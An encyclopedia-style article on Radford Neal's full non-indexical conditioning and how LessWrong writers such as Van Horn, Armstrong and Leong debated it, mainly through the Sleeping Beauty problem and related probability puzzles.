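# Radford Neal's full non-indexical conditioning in the LessWrong debates on anthropic reasoning

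## Sleeping Beauty and Neal's rule

Anthropic reasoning is reasoning from one's existence as an observer at a particular place and time to conclusions about the rest of the world. The statistician Radford Neal proposed a rule for it, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), in a University of Toronto technical report, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Writers on LessWrong, a discussion forum devoted to rationality, later debated the rule. Under FNC, a reasoner treats every one of their memories as evidence but states that evidence without indexicals, which are words such as "I", "now" or "today" whose reference depends on who uses them and when, so "I have these memories" becomes "someone has these memories".

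Most of the LessWrong argument is about the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands Tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of the waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. What probability should she then give to Heads? Elga (2000) introduced the problem to philosophy in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* and credits the name to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker.

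### Halfers and thirders

People who answer 1/2 are called halfers. The best known of them, the philosopher David Lewis, replied to Elga in 2001. He argued that Beauty gives Heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, when she already knows that she will wake at least once however the coin falls. She therefore learns nothing new on waking and has no reason to change that probability.

Thirders answer 1/3, since over many repetitions of the experiment, a third of all wakings follow Heads. Elga also gave a proof that needs no repetition. On waking, Beauty might be in any of three situations: Heads and Monday, Tails and Monday, or Tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed Tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because they would feel the same to her. The researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so they could leave the toss until that night. If she learned that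 it was Monday, she would then be giving odds on a fair coin still to be tossed, so she should think Heads and Tails equally likely. All three situations are therefore equally probable, and only one of them includes Heads.

Under Lewis's answer, a halfer who divides the Tails half evenly between the two days gives 1/2 to Heads and Monday and 1/4 to each Tails day. If someone then tells her that it is Monday, she must raise Heads to 2/3. Neal finds this ridiculous, since by then she knows nothing relevant that distinguishes her from anyone else guessing a coin toss after a good night's sleep. Some halfers avoid this result by keeping the probability of Heads at 1/2 both before and after the news. In *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, a survey of the hundred or so articles on the problem, Winkler (2017) lists the ways they have avoided the ordinary arithmetic of conditional probability and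 judges that the thirder view has become dominant. The debate continues, however. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) offers a new argument against Lewis's position, in which Beauty dreams before the researchers wake her.

Elga's proof did not fully explain why Beauty changes her mind, however. He agreed with the halfers that she receives no new information, in the sense of evidence that rules out some way the world might have been. But he said her probability still moves from 1/2 to 1/3 because her own position in time has become relevant to the coin. Elga presented it as a surprising lesson of the puzzle that a perfectly rational person can change her mind about a coin without new evidence or any lapse of reason. Neal also answers 1/3, but on his account Beauty does have new evidence.

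### Conditioning on everything

Neal starts from the principle, which few statisticians would dispute, that one should condition on all the evidence one has. In practice everyone leaves most of it out, as when someone working out the odds at cards ignores the wallpaper. This is safe only if the omitted facts are irrelevant, and including irrelevant facts would not change the answer. FNC therefore conditions on everything in a person's memory, however trivial. It does this by using the probability, under each hypothesis, that someone with exactly those memories exists.

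When Beauty wakes, her memory contains many details, some of which differ between Monday and Tuesday. In Neal's example, a fly on the wall may crawl upwards on Monday and downwards on Tuesday. Her heart rate and blood glucose will also differ slightly between the days, which affects her thoughts. None of this helps her tell which day it is, but it does matter how likely her exact experience is under Heads and under Tails. Let ε be the very small probability that a given waking produces exactly the experience she is now having. If the coin landed Heads, she wakes once, so the experience occurs with probability ε. If it landed Tails, she wakes twice, so the probability that it occurs at least once is 2ε, less a negligible correction for its occurring both times. Since Heads and Tails were equally likely at the start and the evidence is twice as probable under Tails, the probability of Heads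 is now 1/3. Any sufficiently detailed experience would give the same result, whichever way the fly crawled.

The argument depends on ε being tiny. *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?* (Van Horn 2018) gives a formula for when it is not. Neal thinks ε will be tiny in any realistic version of the experiment, and he suspects that people find the problem puzzling partly because they tacitly imagine otherwise. Lewis wrote that Beauty's total evidence on Tuesday would be exactly the same as on Monday, and Elga allowed that she might know on Sunday exactly what sensations she would wake to. Neal considers perfect memory erasure only mildly fantastical, but he thinks it is arguably impossible in principle for two days of human experience to match in every detail.

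Neal uses a second example to explain why his rule requires conditioning on *every* memory, not just the memory of waking up in the experiment. An experimenter recruits between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely beforehand. Every subject tosses a coin three times and records the result. You are a subject, you have recorded Heads, Tails, Tails (HTT), and you want to know how many subjects there are.

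The least detailed non-indexical version of what you know is that someone recorded HTT. With n subjects, the chance of this is 1 − (7/8)ⁿ. Bayes' rule then gives probabilities that rise from 0.0093 for one subject to 0.0690 for twenty. Neal calls this inference invalid. In the ordinary calculation, if the experimenter draws subjects from a pool of M people, your chance of being among them is n/M, and your chance of then tossing HTT is 1/8 whatever n is. The probability of n subjects is therefore proportional to n. It equals n/210, where 210 is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20, and rises from 0.0048 to 0.0952. Twenty subjects are thus twenty times as probable as one. If you use only the fact that someone recorded HTT, they are only about seven times as probable, because with a dozen subjects there is already an 80 per cent chance that somebody tosses HTT, and each further subject adds little.

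FNC reaches the same figures as the ordinary calculation without relying on the word "you". You know that a person with your age, hair colour, schooling, and tastes in music and food recorded HTT. Let ε now be the minute chance that a given subject fits the whole description. The chance that a given subject fits it and also tosses HTT is ε/8. The chance that one of n subjects does so is almost exactly nε/8, since the chance of two such people in one experiment is negligible. Bayes' rule gives n/210 again. The personal details carry no information about the size of the experiment. They pick out one person, and knowing that this person is you then adds no further information.

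The LessWrong post *Your existence is informative* uses the same device, starting from a problem raised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a world with enough scientists, somebody will misread a thermometer, so the fact that someone measured a solution at 15 degrees is little evidence about the solution's temperature. One can keep adding details, such as that the table was blue chipboard, until the whole observation is unlikely to occur even once in a given world. The post identifies FNC as the limit of that process, though its author finds the approach implausible.

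### Doing without a reference class

Before Neal, such problems were usually approached with two assumptions that go back to the literature on the Doomsday Argument. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), one reasons as if one were drawn at random from a set of observers called the reference class, which might be all humans, all intelligent beings, or all of Beauty's wakings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), one treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. According to a note in LessWrong's entry *Self-Indication Assumption*, the site uses "SIA" for what Bostrom called SSA and SIA combined.

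If the reference class is Beauty's wakings, SSA alone gives the halfer answer, because her experience is as probable given Heads as given Tails. Adding SIA gives Tails twice the prior weight of Heads, because Tails has twice as many wakings, and the probability of Heads falls to 1/3.

A short calculation shows why FNC agrees here with SIA and SSA combined. Suppose theories A and B start out equally probable. Theory A implies C_A observers in the reference class, each with a chance ε_A of having your exact memories, and theory B implies C_B observers, each with a chance ε_B. SIA weights each theory by its number of observers, and SSA then multiplies that weight by the chance that a randomly drawn observer has your memories. The odds of A against B are therefore ε_A C_A to ε_B C_B. FNC instead weights each theory by the chance that at least one observer has your memories, which for independent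 observers is 1 − (1 − ε)^C. When εC is close to zero, this is very nearly εC, so the odds are almost the same. They differ substantially only when a second person with your memories becomes likely, which takes an enormously large universe, and Neal limits his rule to universes smaller than that.

The product εC is the expected number of people with your memories, so it doesn't depend on the choice of reference class. Widening the class to include creatures who could never have had your memories raises C and lowers the average ε in proportion, which leaves the product unchanged. FNC doesn't use a reference class at all. It requires only a way to compute the probability that an observer with your memories exists.

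Under SSA alone, Beauty's answer depends on the choice of reference class, as Neal shows by adding a Prince who sleeps in the same room. The researchers wake him on both days whatever the coin does, with the same loss of memory in between. One day he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too. Under Heads that happens on one of his two wakings and under Tails on both, so he gives Heads 1/3. Beauty has the same information and can follow his reasoning, so if she sticks to 1/2 she has to explain why her probability should differ from his. She could agree with him by using SSA with a reference class that covers both of them, but then they would both say 2/5, a number nobody had proposed. If the class is widened to include every waking of every human being, the answer becomes very nearly 1/3.

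The Doomsday Argument has the same weakness on a larger scale. Suppose you think it equally likely that 10¹¹ or 10¹⁴ humans will ever live, and you learn that you are roughly the 60 billionth. SSA, with all humans as the reference class, cuts the probability of the larger total from 1/2 to about 1/1000, because such an early position is much less likely if 10¹⁴ humans will live. Neal objects that this result depends on whether extinct hominids count as human, or on how many people lived in prehistoric China. FNC leaves the probability at 1/2, because someone with your memories and your place in the order of births is equally likely to exist under either hypothesis.

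Neal describes what a person would have to believe for the halfer answer to be right. They would have to believe that each waking of Beauty has a unique "essence" beyond its memories, and that she somehow knows her own. A second waking would then not make her evidence more likely, because Beauty on the other day would have the wrong essence. Conditioning on her essence as well as her memories therefore gives 1/2. Neal regards such essences as mystical and sees no need for them unless leaving them out leads to something implausible.

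### The Sailor's Child

Neal built a version of Sleeping Beauty that could happen to anyone, because people might suspect that the dispute is an artefact of a strange set-up involving memory-erasing drugs. A sailor travels between two ports, and a woman in each would like to have his child. He tosses a coin. If it lands Tails, he will have a child with each woman, and if it lands Heads, he will have only one child, with the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, a book he owns but has never read. You are his child. You and your mother know how he decided, but neither of you has seen the book or knows whether the other woman had a child. How probable is it that you are his only child?

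Under Tails, your mother was certain to have a child by the sailor. Under Heads, her chance was 1/2, because you don't know which city the book lists first. Your birth is twice as probable under Tails, so the probability of Heads is 1/3, and you have a half-sibling with probability 2/3. Neal suggests that anyone in doubt should ask the mother, who will reach the same figure without being tempted to wonder whether she might have been the other child. If you later learn that the book lists your city first, then your birth was certain either way and the probability of Heads returns to 1/2, as it does in Elga's analysis when Beauty learns that it is Monday.

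Neal treats the two awakened Beauties as "children" of the Beauty who fell asleep on Sunday, far more alike than the half-siblings in the Sailor's Child problem but otherwise in the same position. The parallel is close but not exact, and Van Horn said in the comments under his post that it was not immediately obvious to him. He concluded that the Sailor's Child matches a modified Sleeping Beauty in which her two wakings can never feel the same and, after Heads, a second coin decides whether she wakes on Monday or Tuesday. Neither modification changes the answer of 1/3, but because of them a determined halfer can accept the calculation for the Sailor's Child and still refuse to apply it to Beauty.

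For a long time, LessWrong readers linked to Neal's report in comment threads, often in arguments about the Doomsday Argument. Then in May 2018, Van Horn, who had been a halfer until he read the report, called it underappreciated and based a full post on it. He followed this on June 2 with *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*, on identity and betting. A rebuttal appeared on June 19, and Neal joined the discussion in the comments.

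## How the answer changes with the amount remembered

In *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, Van Horn applies Neal's rule to the case where Beauty's two days may be alike. Her probability of Heads can then be anywhere from 1/3 to 1/2, depending on how much she has perceived since waking and still remembers. A random detail unrelated to the coin can therefore change her answer, and several LessWrong readers thought no sound rule would allow that.

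### Van Horn's formula

Van Horn writes *y* for everything that Beauty remembers perceiving since she woke. The chance that *y* occurs on Monday is p. The coin doesn't affect what Beauty experiences on Monday, and her experiences give no clue to which day it is, so if the coin lands Tails, p is also the chance that *y* occurs on Tuesday. The formula also uses the overlap probability q, which is the chance, if the coin lands Tails, that the experience Beauty has on one day also occurs on the other.

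When Beauty is awake, she knows that *y* occurs on Monday or on Tuesday, or on both. If the coin lands Heads, it can occur only on Monday, and the chance of that is p. If the coin lands Tails, the chance is p for Monday plus p for Tuesday, less pq for the case in which it occurs on both days, which the sum would otherwise count twice. That comes to p(2 − q). Heads and Tails each started at 1/2, so Bayes' rule gives:

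Pr(Heads) = ½p / [½p + ½p(2 − q)] = 1/(3 − q)

Since p cancels, the answer depends only on how likely Beauty's experience is to happen again, not on how rare it is. Neal assumed that the two days vary independently, so q equals p, which he calls ε. Rarity matters in his version only because a rare experience is unlikely to happen again.

Van Horn suspects that the form of this evidence has made the problem so hard. Normally one learns the value of a known variable, such as the temperature at noon on Monday, but Beauty learns a value without learning whether it belongs to Monday or Tuesday.

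If someone tells her that it is Monday, her evidence becomes "*y* occurs on Monday", which has probability p however the coin lands. Her probability of heads therefore becomes 1/2, as Elga said it should, whatever the value of q.

### Marbles, identical days and random bits

Van Horn makes q exactly zero by imagining an urn with one white marble and one black. On Monday the experimenters draw a marble at random and put it on the nightstand, where Beauty will see it as soon as she wakes. If they wake her again on Tuesday, they first swap it for the other marble. She is therefore certain to see a different marble each time she wakes, so the probability of Heads is exactly 1/3. The marble alone distinguishes the two days, as the flies and heartbeats do in Neal's account.

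At the other extreme, Beauty might be an AI, and the experimenters might control her perceptions completely and give her exactly the same experiences on both days. Then q = 1 and the answer is 1/2. Lewis's argument that she learns nothing relevant on waking is correct for this Beauty. If she then hears that it is Monday, she stays at 1/2, as do the halfers who refuse to raise Heads to 2/3 at that point.

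Van Horn's third case lies between the two. Beauty is again an AI, but after waking she perceives only a string of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. After n bits, the chance that the other day's string matches is 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability of Heads is 1/(3 − 2⁻ⁿ), whichever bits she receives. Her probability starts at 1/2, drops to 2/5 after one bit and 4/11 after two, and is about 0.3334 after ten.

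The experimenters can also set Beauty's answer in advance to any value from 1/3 to 1/2 by making the two days identical with probability q and different otherwise. For example, setting q to 7/9 makes her answer 0.45.

One commenter complained that conditioning on irrelevant data is useless and misleading. Van Horn replied that "irrelevant" just means that conditioning on the data leaves the probability unchanged, and that in his calculation the probability does change. His reply is fair if he is right about what Beauty's evidence is.

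### A change of mind that Beauty can foresee

A LessWrong user, travisrm89, asked how a random bit could affect Beauty's view of the coin at all. If she knows she will lower her probability of Heads whichever bit she receives, shouldn't she have lowered it already? The question relies on conservation of expected evidence, the principle that one's present probability equals the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after the next observation. The AI Beauty seems to violate this principle, because on waking she gives Heads a probability of 1/2 but knows she will lower it to 2/5 whether the bit is 0 or 1.

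Van Horn replied in *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2* that the principle holds only when the possible observations cannot occur together. Under FNC, a Beauty who receives a 0 conditions on "Beauty sees a 0 on some day", and one who receives a 1 conditions on "Beauty sees a 1 on some day". Both statements are true if the coin lands Tails and the two days bring different bits. Each statement has probability 1/2 under Heads and 3/4 under Tails, which averages to 5/8, so the two probabilities sum to 5/4. Weighting the later probability of Heads, 2/5 in each case, by 5/8 gives 5/8 × 2/5 + 5/8 × 2/5 = 1/2, Beauty's initial probability of Heads.

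This arithmetic is right, and it shows that FNC doesn't contradict the probability calculus, but it may not answer travisrm89. Suppose an outsider asks, once the experiment is over, whether Beauty saw a 0 on any day. The answer will be yes with probability 5/8, and the outsider should then give Heads a probability of 2/5. It will be no with probability 3/8, and the outsider should then raise Heads to 2/3. Weighted by how likely each answer is, these average to 1/2, and the outsider can't tell in advance whether the answer will raise or lower the probability of Heads.

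Beauty never gets the answer that would raise the probability of Heads. Whichever bit she sees, she learns that it occurred, but she never learns that either bit failed to occur. Van Horn's rule has her treat the bit she sees as the outsider treats a yes. travisrm89's question was in effect why she should, and the reply only restates the rule. A commenter under the second post similarly objected that Van Horn was again equating an observation with the existence of at least one observer who makes it. Each observer sees a single bit unconnected with anything of interest, so the bit shouldn't help any of them.

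Van Horn challenged this critic to produce a better statement of what Beauty has learned. He required the statement to mean the same thing on every day of the experiment, whether Beauty or an experimenter says it. He thought "I see a 0 today" fails this requirement. Whether the statement has to meet the requirement is also disputed.

He also pointed out that a halfer could ask any thirder travisrm89's question, since Beauty knows on Sunday that she will answer 1/3 on Monday. This weakens the objection as a case against FNC in particular. But the usual thirder changes her mind between Sunday and waking, and she may wake twice without knowing it. She then stays at 1/3 when a random bit arrives. Van Horn's AI Beauty changes her mind while awake, with no memory loss between one probability and the next.

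### One copy or a thousand

Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropics* (January 14, 2019), a LessWrong post whose full title calls FNC "inconsistent", uses an example without sleeping or waking. Suppose the universe contains either one copy of you or N copies, with equal probability. The copies start out identical and never communicate. Each then sees and remembers K random bits, independently of the others. You have seen a particular string of bits and want to know whether you are the only copy.

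With one copy, the chance that someone sees your string is 2⁻ᴷ. With N copies it is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᴷ)ᴺ. FNC compares the two, and for N = 1,000 it gives these results:

| Bits remembered (K) | Chance that someone sees your string: one copy | Chance that someone sees your string: 1,000 copies | Probability of the one-copy universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | almost 1 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0.031 | almost 1 | 0.030 |
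| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.62 | 0.0016 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.00095 | 0.0010 |

For the first few bits, at least one of a thousand copies will almost certainly see any given string, while a single copy becomes half as likely to see it with each added bit. The odds on the one-copy universe therefore halve with each bit. The fall slows at around ten bits, when there are about as many possible strings as copies. After that, each bit roughly halves the chance that your string appears in either universe, so the probability of the one-copy universe settles close to 1/1001. SIA, which counts observers, gives 1/1001 before anyone has seen a bit. Armstrong notes that FNC becomes exactly SIA in the limit of infinitely many remembered bits.

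At K = 0, you already know that you will see some string and that every string has the same effect, so you can foresee that your probability for the one-copy universe will fall from 1/2 to about a thousandth. Armstrong calls this time inconsistency. In another post, *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, he argues that SIA also violates conservation of expected evidence.

Armstrong then considers what happens if the copies forget their bits. If they forget all but the last of the 20, the probability of the one-copy universe rises from 0.001 back to 1/3, and if they forget that bit too, it returns to 1/2. Predictable shifts after forgetting aren't unique to FNC. A juror who knows that she will forget the decisive testimony can also predict that her confidence in the verdict will return to its earlier level. But she loses evidence about the crime, while Armstrong's copies lose a record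 of coin tosses that had nothing to do with how many copies there were, and the probability they assign to the one-copy universe still rises more than three-hundredfold.

In one of the post's few comments, a reader suggested that the effect might be desirable, because people could then shift their expected probabilities by choosing what to remember. Choosing to forget would not change how many copies exist.

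Another commenter thought FNC was also broken because it gives the right answer to a different problem. Suppose all the copies agree beforehand to guess the size of the universe only if their first bit is a 0. Over many trials, someone guesses in half of the one-copy universes and in nearly all of the thousand-copy universes. Of the universes in which someone guesses, a third have one copy, which is FNC's figure for K = 1. But the copies in Armstrong's story made no such agreement, and those who see a 1 also reason about the universe. Someone therefore reasons in every universe, and half of the universes have one copy. Of the copies, only one in 1,001 is alone. FNC's 1/3 matches neither fraction, so a defender of the rule has to say what it is the frequency of, or deny, as Van Horn does for Sleeping Beauty, that a one-time experiment involves frequencies.

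A third reader thought the case was just the standard Sleeping Beauty paradox, and suspected that the probabilities before and after seeing the bits are answers to slightly different questions. The reply was that Sleeping Beauty involves amnesia or duplication before the expected information arrives. In Armstrong's case, the copies already exist when you assign the probability of 1/2, and afterwards you only watch some coin tosses. So the feature that distinguishes the AI Beauty from the usual thirder also appears here, and it is harder to excuse because nobody falls asleep.

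### Nearly identical days

The commenter who had criticised Van Horn's reply to travisrm89 also objected that FNC treats identical experiences very differently from almost identical ones. Suppose that on Monday Beauty will see a dot in the exact centre of her field of vision, and that on Tuesday, if she wakes, the dot will be too slightly to the right for her to notice. The commenter argued that this shift shouldn't affect what she thinks about the coin. Setting a tolerance within which two experiences count as the same doesn't help, because sameness would then not be transitive. In a long row of dots, each may look the same as its neighbour although the first and last plainly differ.

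Van Horn's formula changes smoothly with q, so any jump must come from q itself. His model assumes that Beauty can distinguish only a finite number of perceptions, so a shift too small to perceive leaves q at 1. If her senses are noiseless, at some point a tiny further shift must turn one perception into the next. q then drops from 1 to 0, and her answer drops from 1/2 to 1/3. But a human Beauty's senses are noisy, so even a dot in exactly the same place would look slightly different to her on the two days. The rest of her experience would differ too, so q is already close to 0 and moving the dot hardly affects it. The objection is therefore serious only for a Beauty whose experiences can repeat perfectly.

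Neal denies that such a Beauty belongs in the problem. He told LessWrong readers that Van Horn's analysis looked correct to him, but that he couldn't be sure unless p and q were both close to zero, because other cases are "fantastical" and may be impossible. He considers the usual problem only mildly fantastical because people do forget whole episodes after drinking or a head injury. The drug needn't work perfectly either, since a small chance of vaguely remembering Monday would hardly change Beauty's probabilities.

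Two days that match in every detail are highly fantastical by comparison. The obvious method, copying the state of Beauty's mind before Monday and restoring it for Tuesday, could never produce an exact match because quantum states cannot be cloned. If Beauty is a computer program instead, we must assume that a computer can have a mind, which nobody has proved. And if someone else controls all of her inputs, Neal doubts that she has grounds for believing anything about the outside world, including what the researchers told her about the coin. He warns that people reasoning about such cases can easily rely on common-sense assumptions that the premise has made false.

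An opponent in the comments answered that thought experiments are always idealised, since no real coin is perfectly fair and geometry uses points without dimensions. Neal replied that a coin with a 50.01 per cent chance of Heads is very close to the ideal one, whereas a Beauty who can know on Sunday exactly what she will experience on Monday is unlike any human being. Van Horn's formula supports him, since making the coin perfectly fair barely changes the answer, while replacing ordinary days with identical ones changes it from 1/3 to 1/2.

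This also makes travisrm89's question much less of a problem for a human Beauty. Her heartbeat and stray thoughts already distinguish her waking, so she doesn't stay at 1/2 until she notices some further detail. Van Horn is a little more cautious and allows that her answer may still be well above 1/3 if she has only just woken or perceives very little. But Neal's distinction doesn't defend the rule in the cases Van Horn and Armstrong constructed, where the copies or days really are identical at first. Neal doesn't trust anyone's intuitions about those cases, including the intuition that each copy should count. He asks whether three computers running the same AI in step, and producing exactly the same thoughts, amount to three AIs or only one.

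## What Beauty learns on waking

FNC has Beauty condition on the statement that her experience *y* occurs on at least one day. If she were allowed to condition instead on the simpler statement that *y* is occurring today, seeing a random bit would give her no evidence about the coin, because today's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 however the coin fell. Van Horn rules out the simpler statement on logical grounds.

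### Whether "today is Monday" is a proposition

In *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, Van Horn treats probability theory as an extension of classical propositional logic, in which a proposition's truth value never changes. "The coin lands Heads" is a proposition because its truth value is the same on Sunday as on Wednesday, even though nobody knows it on Sunday. "Today is Monday" is true one day and false the next, so Van Horn calls it a predicate, a template such as "day *t* is a Monday" that becomes a proposition only when someone fills in *t*. He adds that Elga's three situations aren't mutually exclusive, since after Tails Beauty goes through both Monday and Tuesday. Philosophers usually handle such statements with centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a particular person and time marked. Van Horn complains that the writers who apply these to Sleeping Beauty have never supplied the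 logic they would need. He also argues that physics doesn't need a "now" because it writes time and place into its formulas.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter, thought this was backwards. Suppose Beauty gets a cookie after Monday's interview and ice cream after Tuesday's. She can surely have beliefs about whether a cookie is coming in five minutes. She has an internal sense of time but no direct access to the calendar, so Steiner thought she starts from "now" and has to work out whether it is Monday. Another commenter, Dacyn, saw no conflict with classical logic. Its rules work on "today is Monday" as long as "today" keeps the same meaning throughout an argument, and Beauty's argument is short enough to finish before midnight, according to a comment under *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*.

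Van Horn cited a textbook by the logician Richard Epstein, which excludes words such as "I" and "now" because what they refer to may shift during a discussion. Jeff Jo, his most persistent critic, replied that nothing shifts while Beauty is answering, and that probabilities exist to express ignorance like hers about which day it is. Both therefore agreed that "today" must keep the same referent, but Jeff Jo meant during the interview, while Van Horn meant throughout the experiment, from Sunday to Wednesday.

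Jeff Jo offered a case in which Beauty wakes only once, on a day picked by the roll of a die, and gives "today is Wednesday" a probability of 1/6. Van Horn accepted that probability. Beauty wakes on only one day in this case, so she can replace "today" with "the day on which Beauty wakes". In the original problem, if the coin lands Tails, she wakes on two days, and she can replace "today" with a description only if something she perceives distinguishes them.

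Jeff Jo also tried to remove the day from the problem. The experimenters toss a quarter and a nickel on Sunday and wake Beauty on Monday unless both coins show Heads. That night they turn the nickel over, and on Tuesday they apply the same test. As in the original problem, she wakes once if the quarter landed Heads and twice if it landed Tails. On waking, she knows that the coins don't both show Heads, which leaves three equally likely combinations. The quarter shows Heads in one of them, so the answer is 1/3. Van Horn replied that this argument still depends on which side the nickel shows *today*. Without the indexical there are four possible histories, because the quarter can land Heads or Tails and the nickel can show Heads on Monday and Tails on Tuesday, or the reverse. Beauty wakes at least once in all four, so waking rules out none of them.

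Neal's own view is less strict. He thinks the problem doesn't need the word "today", but that using it may be harmless. He says that if Beauty took an axe to the wall, went outside and asked a passer-by, she would find out what day it was, and that it was already that day before she asked. He also rejects the idea that probability theory can't handle a question containing an indexical. Suppose a doctor tells a cancer patient that the chance of survival is 10 per cent without chemotherapy and 90 per cent with it. The patient can't dismiss those figures just because "I will survive" contains an indexical.

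FNC can therefore work without Van Horn's ban on "today". If Beauty may use the word, she can also use Elga's argument, which leads to the same answer of 1/3 for a human Beauty. The ban matters when her experiences on the two days might be identical, because FNC and the usual thirder position then give different answers.

### A commitment nobody made

On June 19, 2018, the LessWrong writer Chris Leong published a rebuttal. He accepted Van Horn's arithmetic but thought it answered a different question from the one being asked. Suppose Beauty sees three random bits after waking, and they are 111. The chance of this sequence turning up is 1/8 under Heads and, with two independent days, 1/8 + 1/8 − 1/64, or 15/64, under Tails. From these figures, FNC gives Heads a probability of 8/23, or about 0.35.

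Leong pointed out that these would be the right odds if Beauty had resolved on Sunday to guess only on seeing 111. She could have made other resolutions, with other results:

| Beauty resolves to guess on seeing | Chance that she guesses at least once: Heads | Chance that she guesses at least once: Tails | Probability of Heads, if she guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1/8 | 15/64 | 0.348 |
| 000 or 001 | 1/4 | 7/16 | 0.364 |
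| any sequence | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The answers differ because two guesses in the same experiment count as one, and she guesses on both days more often when she includes more sequences. In the actual problem, Beauty answers no matter what she sees, so Leong concluded that FNC calculates the odds for a commitment she hasn't made.

Neal and Van Horn did not see why commitments mattered. Neal said that Beauty can work out a probability every time she wakes, since she has little else to do. Van Horn said that using less than everything she knows is cherry-picking the evidence. Van Horn's objection rules out the last row of the table, because a Beauty who has seen 111 knows more than that she saw some sequence, and vaguer evidence often supports a different probability. But the first row is right only if "111 occurred at least once" correctly states what she has learned, which Leong disputed.

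Leong proposed his own statement of what Beauty learns: on a day picked at random from those on which she is awake, the sequence was 111. That has a chance of 1/8 under both Heads and Tails, so the bits leave her probability of Heads at 1/2. Van Horn objected that this describes a different experiment, in which a random choice after Tails settles the one day on which she wakes. Leong accepted that the two were equivalent, since only one of her wakings "counts" in his version. He thought both 1/2 and 1/3 could be right, depending on how one extends probability theory to cover repeated wakings.

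Leong saw this as a choice of reference class, between all agents who wake and all agents who wake and see 111. Neal answered that only fantastical problems could seem to need a reference class, and that even there nobody has a basis for choosing one. Leong suggested using everyone able to take the action under consideration. Neal tried this on someone deciding whether to have another child when a cataclysm may soon destroy the Earth. Organisms have been able to have another child for hundreds of millions of years. Any line between those that count and those that don't would be vague, and moving it could change the probabilities by a factor of ten or more.

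### The name of the sailor's child

Neal then asked Leong about the Sailor's Child problem. If Leong agreed that its answer was 1/3 and that it matched Sleeping Beauty, he would have to accept 1/3 for Sleeping Beauty too. Leong wouldn't agree that the Sailor's Child answer was 1/3. He thought it depended on whether one accounts for the possible second child in the probabilities or in the decision theory, and he said that standard probability theory doesn't include a concept of "I".

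Neal replied that one can replace "I" with a name and ask whether Radford Neal has a half-sibling. Leong asked how the child got the name. Suppose the two women are Amy and Barbara. If Amy plans to call her child Radford Neal, there may be nobody with that name, because she may have no child if the coin lands Heads. Or some scheme might ensure that exactly one of the sailor's children always has the name, with a random choice if there are two.

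Under Amy's plan, a Radford Neal exists with probability 1/2 after Heads and with certainty after Tails, so the probability of Heads is 1/3. Under the other scheme he exists either way, so the probability of Heads stays at 1/2. But that scheme changes the problem. After Tails, one of the two children doesn't bear the name, so a child who knew about the scheme would get evidence from bearing it. FNC would then give 1/2 as well. Two mothers in different ports who each choose a name in the ordinary way aren't following this scheme.

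Neal thought the whole matter was irrelevant. He said that a child deciding whether to spend money on a search for a sibling is asking a practical question, and that no adviser would begin by asking how the mother chose the name. Leong eventually wrote that the two of them seemed to be stuck.

### Two coins, both days

A commenter on Van Horn's second post raised a harder case from Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015). The experimenters toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, with the usual loss of memory in between. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and she can't tell the coins apart. She wakes and sees Heads. The probability that the two coins landed the same way seems to be 1/2, because the result of one fair toss gives no information about the other.

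Conitzer aimed the example at halfers who follow the Halfer Rule. They eliminate the possible worlds that the evidence excludes and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. If Beauty sees Heads, she can exclude only the world in which both coins landed Tails. The coins match in one of the three remaining worlds, so the rule gives 1/3, and it gives the same if she sees Tails. She therefore knows on Sunday that she will later think a match less likely than she does then. If the experimenters then tell her what day it is, her probability for a match returns to 1/2, although she has been awake and forgotten nothing since seeing the coin.

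FNC also gives 1/3 if Beauty knows only that she sees Heads at least once. Neal answered that she knows far more. She has seen Heads on a day when her nose itches, her sock has bunched up in her left shoe and a tune from her school band is running through her head. Let ε be the chance that all those details occur on a given day. If both coins landed Heads, the chance that she sees Heads along with those details on at least one day is 2ε − ε². If only one coin landed Heads, the chance is ε. The probability that the coins match is therefore (2 − ε)/(4 − ε), which is almost exactly 1/2 when ε is tiny.

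The commenter asked why anyone should trust the method when Beauty sees more if it fails when she sees only a coin. Neal replied with a version that could really happen. An uncle tosses a coin for each of two children. When they turn 20, each hears in a separate room how their own coin landed, without learning whether it was the first or the second. You are one of them, and yours landed Heads. Neal says it would be an elementary mistake to rule out only the case of two Tails and give a probability of 1/3 that the other coin also landed Heads, because that uses the wrong set of possibilities.

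Suppose one child is right-handed and the other left-handed. The first coin may belong to either, so there are eight equally likely cases. If you are the right-handed child, hearing Heads eliminates four of them. Both coins landed Heads in two of the remaining four, and only yours did in the other two, so the probability that the coins match is 1/2.

The children's handedness has the same effect as the itching nose. Neal admits that the answer is less clear for identical twins who have had exactly the same thoughts and experiences until they hear about their coins. For them ε is 1, and FNC gives 1/3. A single random bit that can differ between them raises this to 3/7. Neal doubts that such twins are possible, but the example is still a stronger objection to FNC than Van Horn's AI Beauty. Halfers at least defend the answer of 1/2 in her case, but Conitzer argues that nobody could reasonably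 hold 1/3 about the two coins. The usual thirder method of counting wakings gives 1/2 whether or not Beauty's nose itches.

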